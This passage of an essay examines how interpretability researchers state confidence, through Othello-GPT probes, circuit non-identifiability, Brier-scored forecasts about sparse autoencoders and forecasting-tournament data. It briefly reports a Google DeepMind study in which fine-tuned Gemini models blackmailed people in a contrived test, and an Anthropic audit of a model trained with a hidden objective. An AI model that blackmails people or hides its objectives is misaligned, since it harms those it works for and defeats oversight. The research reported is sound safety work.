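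Writers can also easily drop careful grades of evidence when they repeat a claim. Nanda co-authored the 2022 paper, but in his grokking write-up later that year he called induction heads "the main mechanism" of in-context learning in large language models, without qualification. The epistemic-status note above that passage covered both confident results and speculation, so readers couldn't tell which this claim was. Writers can drop a percentage just as easily, but they can't turn 65% into a fact without noticing that they have left something out.

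### Research updates in 2026

The lab-meeting warning goes back at least to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), and the team was still using the same words in October 2026. Because the warning never changes, readers can't use it to judge which results are shakier than others, just as they can't use Ana's 60% on every patching experiment. For that, they have to look at the individual notes. Goel and colleagues, for example, say that downstream connections improve the rankings only modestly and that the problem is "far from solved".

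The many numbers in these updates are measurements. In Anthropic's June issue, Der, Kamath and Thompson report that a judge model preferred their new features as a description of a conversational turn 77% of the time, but that the features were worse than the standard ones at picking out a particular turn (74% against 95%). They give no probability for any explanation of the difference.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal 2026 post from Google DeepMind, follows the same pattern. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example responses. The team found that Gemini models behaved much the same on safety tests whether or not they had gone through the later stages of training. It gave 95% confidence intervals for the test scores, which cover chance variation. The team used words to qualify its broader conclusion that pretraining and SFT cause most of Gemini's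 safety-relevant behaviour. It said that it did not want to overstate the claim for other model families, and that it had not expected the result. Without a recorded prediction, readers can't tell whether the team had thought the result slightly unlikely or nearly impossible.

The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, is the closest thing in these updates to Nanda's method. The team listed seven hypotheses about why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. It then trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied the source of the responses. When the responses came from another Gemini model, Flash tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived test. These behaviours did not persist when the responses came from the training data of Olmo, another developer's model.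 That is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining alone had determined the two behaviours.

A later result was harder to interpret. When the team mixed the two sets of responses at random, the confusion about dates rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The team called this "mild evidence" that fine-tuning makes a model adopt whatever overall character best fits its examples, but "certainly not conclusive". A simpler hypothesis, that mild cases of the behaviour get past the filter and generalise, also predicts that more Gemini responses will cause more confusion, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations may be close to 1. The smooth rise is better evidence against a third possibility, that the behaviour switches on all at once. The team could have made "mild" much clearer, without a percentage, by saying which rival explanation the evidence counted against.

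### Checking words afterwards

The most serious objection to verbal confidence is that nobody can score it, even when the outcome is clear. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains an example from outside interpretability. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching, by January 2027, everything that participants in its bug-bounty programme could do to get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and it declared the goal complete in October. If "moderate" meant 55%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.20, hardly better than a coin flip. If it meant 85%, the score is 0.02. Nobody outside the company can say whether the forecast was too cautious, and the people who wrote it may not have agreed on a figure.

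Verbal estimates are also hard for readers to use before the outcome is known, because people take the same word to mean quite different probabilities. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now favours research that is "likely" to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A researcher deciding whether to join that work might reasonably choose differently if "likely" meant 55% than if it meant 90%.

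Ordered grades are better than loose words. If many papers used the same scale as Olsson and colleagues, someone could test discrimination by checking whether "strong" claims held up more often than "medium" ones. To test calibration, someone would also have to say how often a "medium" claim should turn out true. Even a numerical forecast can't be scored unless people agree on what would make the claim true, as with the 92% forecast about step counts in Turner's maze.

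Leaving out a numerical probability matters more when other people rely on the claim than when only the researcher does. A researcher working alone knows roughly what she meant by "probably", and if she is wrong, she may find out from her next experiment within the hour. Someone who reads the same word in an incident report can't ask her what she meant, and may act on it long before anyone runs another test.

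## The case that mechanistic hypotheses do not fit a probability scale

Replacing "probably" with "70%" only helps if the claim can have a probability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that probabilities suit a narrow set of problems, in which people have already thought of every relevant hypothesis, exactly one is fully true, and they only have to find out which. Interpretability researchers rarely face such problems, because they may not have thought of the right explanation, the ones they have thought of are usually simplifications, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

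### Explanations nobody has thought of

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. In a careful kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. If she started with even odds, Bayes' rule now puts the odds that the kitchen is careless at 3.2 million to one. A sensible inspector would start to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated. If contaminated strips always give a positive result, and she had given contamination a one-in-a-thousand chance beforehand, it would now be about 86% likely. She was nearly certain that the kitchen was careless only because she had not included contaminated strips among her hypotheses.

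Interpretability researchers had a similar surprise with a network that plays the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top predicted move was legal 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model tracked the board internally.

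They first tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. These were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations until a non-linear probe decoded a different board, the model switched to moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

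This mattered well beyond Othello, because many interpretability methods assume that networks store features linearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says that a truly non-linear code would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse engineering. He found the answer while looking at individual neurons. One seemed to be active on odd-numbered moves when a certain square was white and another black, and on even-numbered moves when those colours were reversed. The model plays both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent.

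Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes on 1,000 new games:

| Probe | What it reports for each square | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

"Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so the signal for black and white cancels out over a whole game. A linear probe for colours can do little more than detect empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so detecting those and guessing the rest gives about 75% accuracy. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes worked by combining whose turn it was with whose disc was on the square.

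Suppose that, after reading the first paper, a researcher had given 80% to "the model stores black and white non-linearly" and 20% to "it stores them linearly". Assigning these probabilities would not have prompted her to relabel the squares. The probabilities would also have been hard to score. The linear hypothesis was false as worded. The non-linear one was technically defensible, because computing black and white from the activations does require a non-linear function, but it would have led her to expect a complicated code when the actual one was simple.

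Broader options did better. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had pre-registered a prediction that the probe was doing a computation on top of some linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, thought the representation itself was non-linear. Olah was right, although he hadn't specified which linear features to look for.

In philosophy, the *catch-all hypothesis* is the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Kyle Stanford calls the missing theories "unconceived alternatives", and has argued from the history of science that researchers regularly fail to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the one they accept. The natural reply is to give these alternatives a probability too. Nanda tells researchers who are exploring that most of their probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". The researcher in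 the Othello example might then have written 30% for non-linear, 10% for linear and 60% for everything else. She could base the 60% on experience, by counting how often the explanation her team settled on was missing from its original list.

It is harder to know how evidence should change that figure, because nobody can say how probable an observation is under an explanation they haven't thought of. Suppose a researcher gives 50% to hypothesis A, 30% to B and 20% to unlisted alternatives, then gets a result that had a 60% chance under A and a 20% chance under B.

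- If the result had a 10% chance under the unlisted alternatives, A rises to 79%.
- If it had a 90% chance under them, A rises only to 56%.

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, therefore warn that adding "none of the above" to the list is not a minor technical fix. Abner Shimony, who introduced this catch-all hypothesis into the debate, suggested not assigning it a probability. But A is five times as probable as B in both cases, so the researcher can still compare the hypotheses she has listed.

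Another difficulty is how to assign probability to new hypotheses. John Earman described a new theory as "shaven off" from the catch-all, meaning it takes its initial probability from that reserve and leaves those of the older hypotheses unchanged. He wasn't satisfied with this, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares, and partly because it describes scientific revolutions badly. Othello shows the second problem on a small scale. Once someone thinks that the model might represent pieces as "mine" and "yours", the failure of linear probes for black and white is much weaker evidence for a non-linear code, so the non-linear hypothesis should lose probability before anyone runs another experiment.

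Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a scheme in which old evidence can support a new hypothesis, while the older hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to each other. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that this scheme loses the usual guarantee that someone who keeps collecting evidence will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a fix. A working researcher can manage with a cruder method, comparing the listed hypotheses with each other and raising the reserve whenever a result would be surprising under all of them, as five positive tests should have been for the inspector.

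### Explanations that are only roughly true

Even a complete list of hypotheses doesn't help much if none of them is exactly true. Ngo points out that "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which would rule out mountains. Someone who gives the claim 99% presumably doesn't mean that. Ngo thinks people should ask how close a whole model is to the truth, instead of giving each sentence a probability of being true.

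Mechanistic explanations are often only roughly true. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the Othello model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, the reverse of the order one would expect if it worked out the moves from the board. It still used the board late in the game, since changing its representation of the board changed its moves. They suggest that it also has simpler circuits for endgames, when most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway. "The model works out the board and uses it to choose legal moves" therefore describes the opening well but is incomplete for the endgame. If someone gives it 90%, they might mean that they are confident it is roughly right, or that they expect it to explain nine moves in ten.

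Statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model now in use in social science is false, and that most statisticians' prior degree of belief in their own models is really zero. Bayes' rule will still rank the models, but it only shifts probability towards the best approximation among them, which may be a poor one.

They recommend checking a model by asking where its predictions go wrong. In a study of income and voting in the United States, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Plots of the survey data didn't fit this assumption. The team then let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The team never calculated the probability that a model was true. Nanda and colleagues learned about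 the endgame similarly, by working out what their explanation implied about the order of the layers and finding where it failed.

This is good advice for improving an explanation, but someone who has to act on the explanation still needs to know how far to trust it. For Gelman and Shalizi, the hypothesis worth testing is that the model resembles its target closely enough, in the respects that matter, for people to reason from it reliably. Once someone specifies how close the resemblance must be, that claim is true or false, so it can have a probability.

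Doing this for a neural network requires measuring how well an explanation fits. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of fit. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given set of inputs. An explanation based on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin and one based on a two-step route through Texas both give the right capital, so only explanatory faithfulness can distinguish them. Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, and its definition sets no cut-off.

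A researcher can choose the cut-off herself. For example, she might give a 70% probability that, on new prompts, the steps in her explanation will account for at least 80% of the variation in the matching activations. If she is unsure how good the fit will be, she can give a probability for each of several cut-offs, as in Turner's questionnaire.

A commenter on Ngo's essay similarly suggests asking how many metres off the claim that a shop is "500 metres away" might be, which doesn't require degrees of truth. Ngo replies that an error of 10 kilometres is clearly too large and an error of one metre is fine, but that the speaker has no exact limit in mind. He is probably right about casual remarks, and his point is a good reason not to score a vague hypothesis after the fact, but it is a much weaker objection to a claim whose author wrote the limit down.

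The threshold also has to be hard to reach by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. In the paper's own version, probes used the activations of a language model with random weights to partly predict whether film reviews were positive. A prediction that a probe will reach 65% accuracy may therefore be nearly worthless. It is better to predict how much higher the method will score on the trained network than on a randomised copy.

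### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation can fit a network well without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively, which nobody can do for a language model. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

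The researchers tried every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as simple logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Their test was a stricter version of the California swap, in which changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons had to have the same effect on the output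 every time. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

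These counts probably overstate the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, even if a researcher would describe both in the same words. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. A language model does many things with the same neurons, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. However, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

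If two explanations predict the same result for a test, that test has a likelihood ratio of 1. A researcher who starts at 80% for one of them will still be at 80% after a hundred such tests. Readers may think the experiments support her 80%, when it only reflects what she found plausible before running them. She might prefer the simpler explanation, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments either.

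A better experiment can sometimes distinguish between candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes *overdetermination*, in which a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell them apart. Sometimes both explanations are true. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" both in two steps and by a shortcut, so a researcher could reasonably have given 90% to each route. Her mistake would have been to make the two credences add up to 100%.

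Unstable results are a separate problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that small changes to the input data or to the settings of circuit-finding methods led to very different circuits. Researchers can detect this by repeating the search and reporting how often each component appears. But a component that appears in 95% of the searches doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of belonging to the mechanism, because all the searches rely on the same assumptions.

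A researcher can also accept more than one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic explanation might likewise only need to help people predict and control the network. On this view, the researcher can assign a credence to what the surviving explanations have in common. This works as long as their predictions match, but explanations whose predictions have matched on every prompt so far can still differ on the next one.

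### Ranges instead of single numbers

Another way to handle explanations that the evidence can't separate is to state a range, such as 20% to 80%. Philosophers call these *imprecise probabilities*. Someone with an imprecise probability has a set of credences and updates each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose a researcher thinks anything from 20% to 80% is defensible for explanation A, with the rest on its only rival, B. If she gets a result that is four times as likely under A, the range moves to between 50% and 94%. If she runs a test that both explanations are equally likely to pass, the range stays the same.

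A credence of 50% could mean that about half of similar claims have turned out true, or that the researcher has no evidence that could tell A from B, and the number alone doesn't show which. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that assigning a probability distribution to something the data can't determine solves anything, and think stating bounds is more honest about the uncertainty.

Ranges also help with unlisted alternatives. Wenmackers and Romeijn use sets of probabilities for the catch-all hypothesis that covers them. In the earlier example, hypothesis A started at 50%, and its new probability depended on how likely the result was under explanations nobody had thought of. If that likelihood could be anything from 0 to 100%, A ends up between 54% and 83%. Even the low end is above 50%, so the result supports A, though the researcher can't say exactly how much.

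The main disadvantage of ranges is that they are hard to score. If a hypothesis given a range of 20% to 80% turns out to be true, the two ends have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.04. Scoring the midpoint gives 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. If the better end counts, people can get a perfect score by answering "0% to 100%" to everything. If the worse end counts, any range scores worse than a single number inside it, so people have a reason to sound more precise than they are. It is also too easy to look calibrated, because a forecaster who always says "20% to 80%" will do so as long as between 20% and 80% of the claims turn out to be true.

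A wide range may also fail to settle a decision. If a team would build a monitoring tool around explanation A only if its probability were above 50%, a range of 20% to 80% isn't enough to decide whether to start. The team can still infer from the range that running another test both explanations would pass is a waste of time.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a range for the mechanism and a single number for the next experiment. A researcher might give A a range of 20% to 80% and still give 75% to the claim that patching a certain layer will change the model's answer. If A and B both imply a 75% chance of that result, the forecast is the same whichever is right.

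## Scored predictions about sparse autoencoders

The clearest example in interpretability of predictions that were published and later scored concerns sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating a network's overlapping features. On 5 May 2024, the AI researcher Stephen Casper published ten probabilities for what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper appeared later that month, and he scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024).

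Casper expected the first three because earlier interpretability papers had done similar things. The other seven were more ambitious, and most would have required sparse autoencoders to compete with existing methods on something practical. The full wording of all ten is on the Manifold betting page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

| The paper will… | Credence | Happened? | Outcome minus credence | Squared error |
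|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2. Turn hand-picked features up or down to test what they do | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
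| 5. Show that a model run through its autoencoder loses abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7. Find and fix a new bug absent from that training data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8. Detect anomalous inputs without training for the task | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
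| 9. Make a model robust by training it against disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits to a model, not just edits that suit a known feature | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **374%** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

### Scoring the paper and scoring the forecaster

Casper had assigned a probability p to each thing the paper might do. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each one it did and −p for each one it didn't. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. In the same post he wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability research was closer to safety washing than to practical safety work.

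The score measures whether the paper did more or less than Casper expected. He expected 3.74 of the ten predictions to come true, and three did, which is a small shortfall. His probabilities for the seven ambitious predictions add up to exactly 100%, so he expected one of them to come true. If they were independent, the chance that none would was about one in three on his numbers. The actual result was also the most likely single combination of outcomes on those numbers, so it is weak evidence that anything had gone wrong at Anthropic.

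One judgment call could also have reversed the verdict. A reader asked whether the paper's steering examples, in which researchers adjusted features to change the model's behaviour, counted as a practical task. Casper answered that they were why he had counted prediction 3, but that they didn't satisfy prediction 6 because the paper hadn't compared them with any other way of changing a model. He had originally written that a fix would have to compete with screening the training data to be *useful*, but it was less clear that it had to compete to count. A more generous scorer could have accepted prediction 6, which would have given the paper a score of +0.26.

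The paper also got no credit for anything Casper hadn't listed. Another reader thought it was important to know how well the technique scales to larger models, but none of the ten predictions covered that.

The formula would be useless for scoring Casper himself. Someone who gave every prediction 0% would have scored +3, while someone who gave every prediction 30% would have scored 0, the same as someone who foresaw every result. This happens because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The Brier score prevents this by squaring the errors. It is called a *proper scoring rule* because it rewards honest forecasts.

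Casper's Brier score was 0.022. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 0% every time would have scored 0.30. He did very well, but a good score was easier to get on these questions. Someone who knew only that the first three items had precedents and the other seven were ambitious could have given 85% to each of the first three and 15% to each of the rest, and would have scored 0.0225. With 90% and 10%, they would have scored 0.010, much better than Casper. He deserves credit for separating the two groups, but we can't tell whether his finer distinctions between 5% and 25% were justified, because none of those seven things happened.

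He was also somewhat lucky. If his credences had been exactly right, his score would have averaged about 0.10 over many such lists.

### Eight predictions about "the next paper"

Later in 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time he stated explicitly that the method had to be competitive with suitable alternatives in a fair test. He gave 60% to finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data. He had given 25% to a similar claim in May, but several demonstrations since then had encouraged him. He gave between 10% and 20% to each of the other seven, which included detecting anomalies and finding new attacks on a model.

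Casper's eight probabilities add up to 165%, meaning he expected 1.65 of the items on average. The total can exceed 100% because several items could happen in the same paper. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought it should be well under 100% for a paper from his team. If the team got a good result on any one item, it would probably publish that result alone instead of waiting for another. Its next paper might also report a negative result, study sparse autoencoders for their own sake, or describe a use that wasn't on the list.

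Shah's broader objection was that "the next paper" is a fragile resolution criterion, because it depends on how a team divides its work into publications. He recommended predicting outcomes by a specific date instead. Casper replied that 1.65 matched his expectations, but promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing really well. A reader suggested that Casper had implicitly meant the next *big* paper, one about as newsworthy as Anthropic's. That interpretation makes 1.65 more plausible, but someone would then have to decide which papers were big, probably after reading them.

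It is unclear whether Casper ever scored all eight predictions. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) was one candidate for the next paper. In it, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know about it to investigate. Casper wrote a follow-up called *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. In the discussion, he said he was assuming that researchers could steer a model with the relevant features once they had identified them, and that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge. That assumption may be reasonable, but the 60% prediction required both finding a harmful behaviour and fixing it.

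Accepting that prediction and rejecting the other seven would give Casper a Brier score of 0.041, while rejecting all eight would give him 0.066. His own formula would give the paper −0.65 or −1.65, respectively. Either way, his forecasts look good and the paper looks disappointing, largely because he already thought most of the listed outcomes were unlikely.

### Two markets

Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions, and the price serves as a group estimate of the probability. Users bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items on Casper's original list by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Shah's objection didn't apply to this market because it had a deadline and counted work from anyone.

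Since the first three had already happened, this required five of the other seven. If the seven were independent, the chance of that was below one in a thousand on Casper's figures. But his figures were for a single paper, whereas the market allowed a year of work by the whole field. An earlier copy of the Manifold page shows a probability of 16%. The market resolved "no" on 2 June, after its creator said they presumed the target hadn't been met and gave people a few days to argue otherwise. Only 18 people had traded. The outcome is weak evidence about progress, because anything from three to seven successes would have produced a "no".

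Nanda posted a better question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. He asked whether anyone would beat baselines on a *downstream task* within a year using sparse autoencoders or another dictionary-learning method. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests, and a baseline is a simpler or more standard method for the same task. The estimate was 63% when Casper published his second list. Casper praised the question's ground rules, thought 63% was surprisingly low, and said he would bet on a higher figure.

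That 63% has a Brier score of 0.14 if the answer was yes and 0.40 if it was no. It is unclear how the question resolved, and either answer is defensible. A few applications held up against baselines, but Google DeepMind's team considered most of them niche or contrived. One involved recognising regular expressions (patterns programmers use to search text), which is a simple concept that is probably easy for sparse autoencoders to capture. The answer to a question about "a downstream task" can depend on one narrow success, even if the method does worse than baselines on nearly every other task.

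### What the comparisons found

After a two-week research sprint, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels published a post arguing that sparse autoencoders were useful for building probes, whose title included the words "Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and described their results as "substantially more negative". Ordinary logistic regression had worked just as well on the case studies that had excited them most. Autoencoder probes had also seemed promising when they combined information from several words, but a stronger baseline removed most of that advantage.

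The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested autoencoder probes on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The researchers expected interpretable features to help most when training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. Autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but a method can do best on several of 113 tasks by luck. The fairer test was whether adding the probes to a set of baseline methods improved the set's performance, and the researchers found no consistent gain.

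Google DeepMind's team got a similar result when it trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team expected autoencoder probes to have an advantage, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in its training data. But probes using a handful of features did almost perfectly on familiar data and worse on the new jailbreaks, while ordinary linear probes did very well on both. The autoencoders did help the team discover a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

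Samuel Marks, who worked on the hidden-objective exercise, disputed what this experiment showed about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if a model's activations were split perfectly into understandable features, a probe built on a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. If he is right, the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that autoencoders find a model's real features, but it is still strong evidence against using autoencoders to build this kind of detector. The team agreed that the experiment alone didn't justify a change of direction, and cited other failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

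*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders have a mixed record because they are poor at acting on known concepts but good at finding unknown ones. In one experiment it cites, four baselines beat the autoencoder at detecting 500 chosen concepts, perhaps partly because autoencoders lose information when they reconstruct activations. But when nobody knows which concept to look for, researchers can't train an ordinary probe. An autoencoder can still list candidates, such as the features of news headlines that predict how many people engage with them.

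The distinction is plausible and fits the results on both sides, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, and one of their two main positive examples is Movva's own earlier work. A better test would be to classify new tasks in advance and predict on which ones autoencoders will outperform other methods.

### Forecasting a research programme

All these predictions are about a research programme, so their probabilities depend on what people try and what they choose to publish. Casper thought someone should try prediction 9, but he gave it only 10% because he didn't think Anthropic was working on it. When he published the second list, he said that nearly all eight could well be possible, so it would be a mistake to read his 10% or 15% as doubt about how neural networks work.

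A market on a mechanism can have the same problem. Manifold's *Is superposition true?* is about superposition, the overlapping of features in a network. Its creator plans to settle the question with a poll, and one reason listed for answering "no" is that researchers have abandoned the area for other approaches. That would be good evidence about the research programme, but it wouldn't affect whether networks overlap their features.

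Researchers haven't lost interest in sparse autoencoders either. Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's June 2026 bulletin, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses them as a point of comparison for tools that auditors might adopt as standard. The theory behind them is less secure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that sparse autoencoders remain widely used, but growing evidence suggests many concepts lie along continuous, often curved shapes rather than separate straight directions. Casper's lists were mostly about whether the method would beat alternatives at known tasks, so they had little to do with its most successful use, suggesting hypotheses.

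There is little sign that any of these forecasts changed what people worked on. Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes the change to trying them on practical tasks. In the first half of 2024, the team had worked on improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. Casper had guessed that the team was already working on applications when Nanda posted his market. If Casper was right, the market was probably a by-product of the change rather than its cause.

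The market and the experiments both addressed whether the method could beat a baseline at a task people wanted done. To find out, the team had to choose a task, build a strong baseline and decide what would count as success. A team could do all of that without estimating a probability such as 63%.

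## Whether precise numbers carry information or false precision

A forecast of 63% may look more exact than "probably" without carrying more information, a problem critics call *false precision*. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction.

The complaint about false precision combines two testable claims. One is that people can't tell claims that are 60% likely from claims that are 70% likely, in which case rounding their numbers would lose no information. The other is that numbers do harm by making readers too trusting or forecasters overconfident. Most of the evidence comes from foreign policy, where analysts have argued about numerical probabilities since the 1950s.

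### What rounding loses

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the first claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts were probabilities that 1,832 people gave between 2011 and 2015 for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts before and after rounding them to imitate vaguer language. To imitate "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", they divided the scale into thirds and moved each forecast to the middle of its third. For phrases such as "we judge", which mean little more than "likely", they divided the scale into halves instead.

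Suppose an interpretability researcher gives 90% to ten patching claims and 70% to ten others, and nine of the first ten and seven of the second ten turn out to be true. Her Brier score is 0.150. If her report instead describes all twenty as "high confidence", readers can't tell which ten she thought were more likely to be true. A reader who takes the label to mean 83%, the middle of the top third of the probability scale, scores 0.161, which is 7% worse.

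Rounding hurts a researcher's score more near the ends of the scale. If she gives 2% to fifty claims and one comes true, her score is 0.020. Moving all fifty to 17%, the middle of the bottom third, worsens it to 0.041. But rounding can also help someone who is overconfident. If she gives ten claims 95% and only seven come true, moving them to 83% improves her score from 0.27 to 0.23. The tournament data could therefore have shown either that rounding improves scores or that it worsens them.

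In fact, rounding made the forecasts worse on average for every group:

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 12% worse | 31% worse |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 6% worse | 15% worse |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 3.3% worse | 18% worse | 49% worse |
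| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6% worse | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their average losses exaggerate the typical loss, but their median losses, from 1.7% to 142%, were still the largest of any group. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be real, but that in geopolitics coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

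Official phrases systematically reduce accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues conclude, but for most people the loss is tiny. On a question where a group scores 0.153, a loss of 0.7% is about 0.001. Three levels of confidence are clearly too few, but seven well-chosen ones keep nearly all of an ordinary forecaster's information. The official scale does better than seven equal categories because its end categories are narrow, with "almost certain" starting at 95%. Rounding superforecasters' numbers into seven equal categories made forecasts near 50% only 1.8% worse on average, but made those in the two end categories 86% worse.

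The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This estimate is cautious because the researchers counted only statistically detectable losses in accuracy, and more forecasts per person might have revealed finer distinctions. Still, it gives little reason to distinguish between a colleague's estimates of 60% and 63%.

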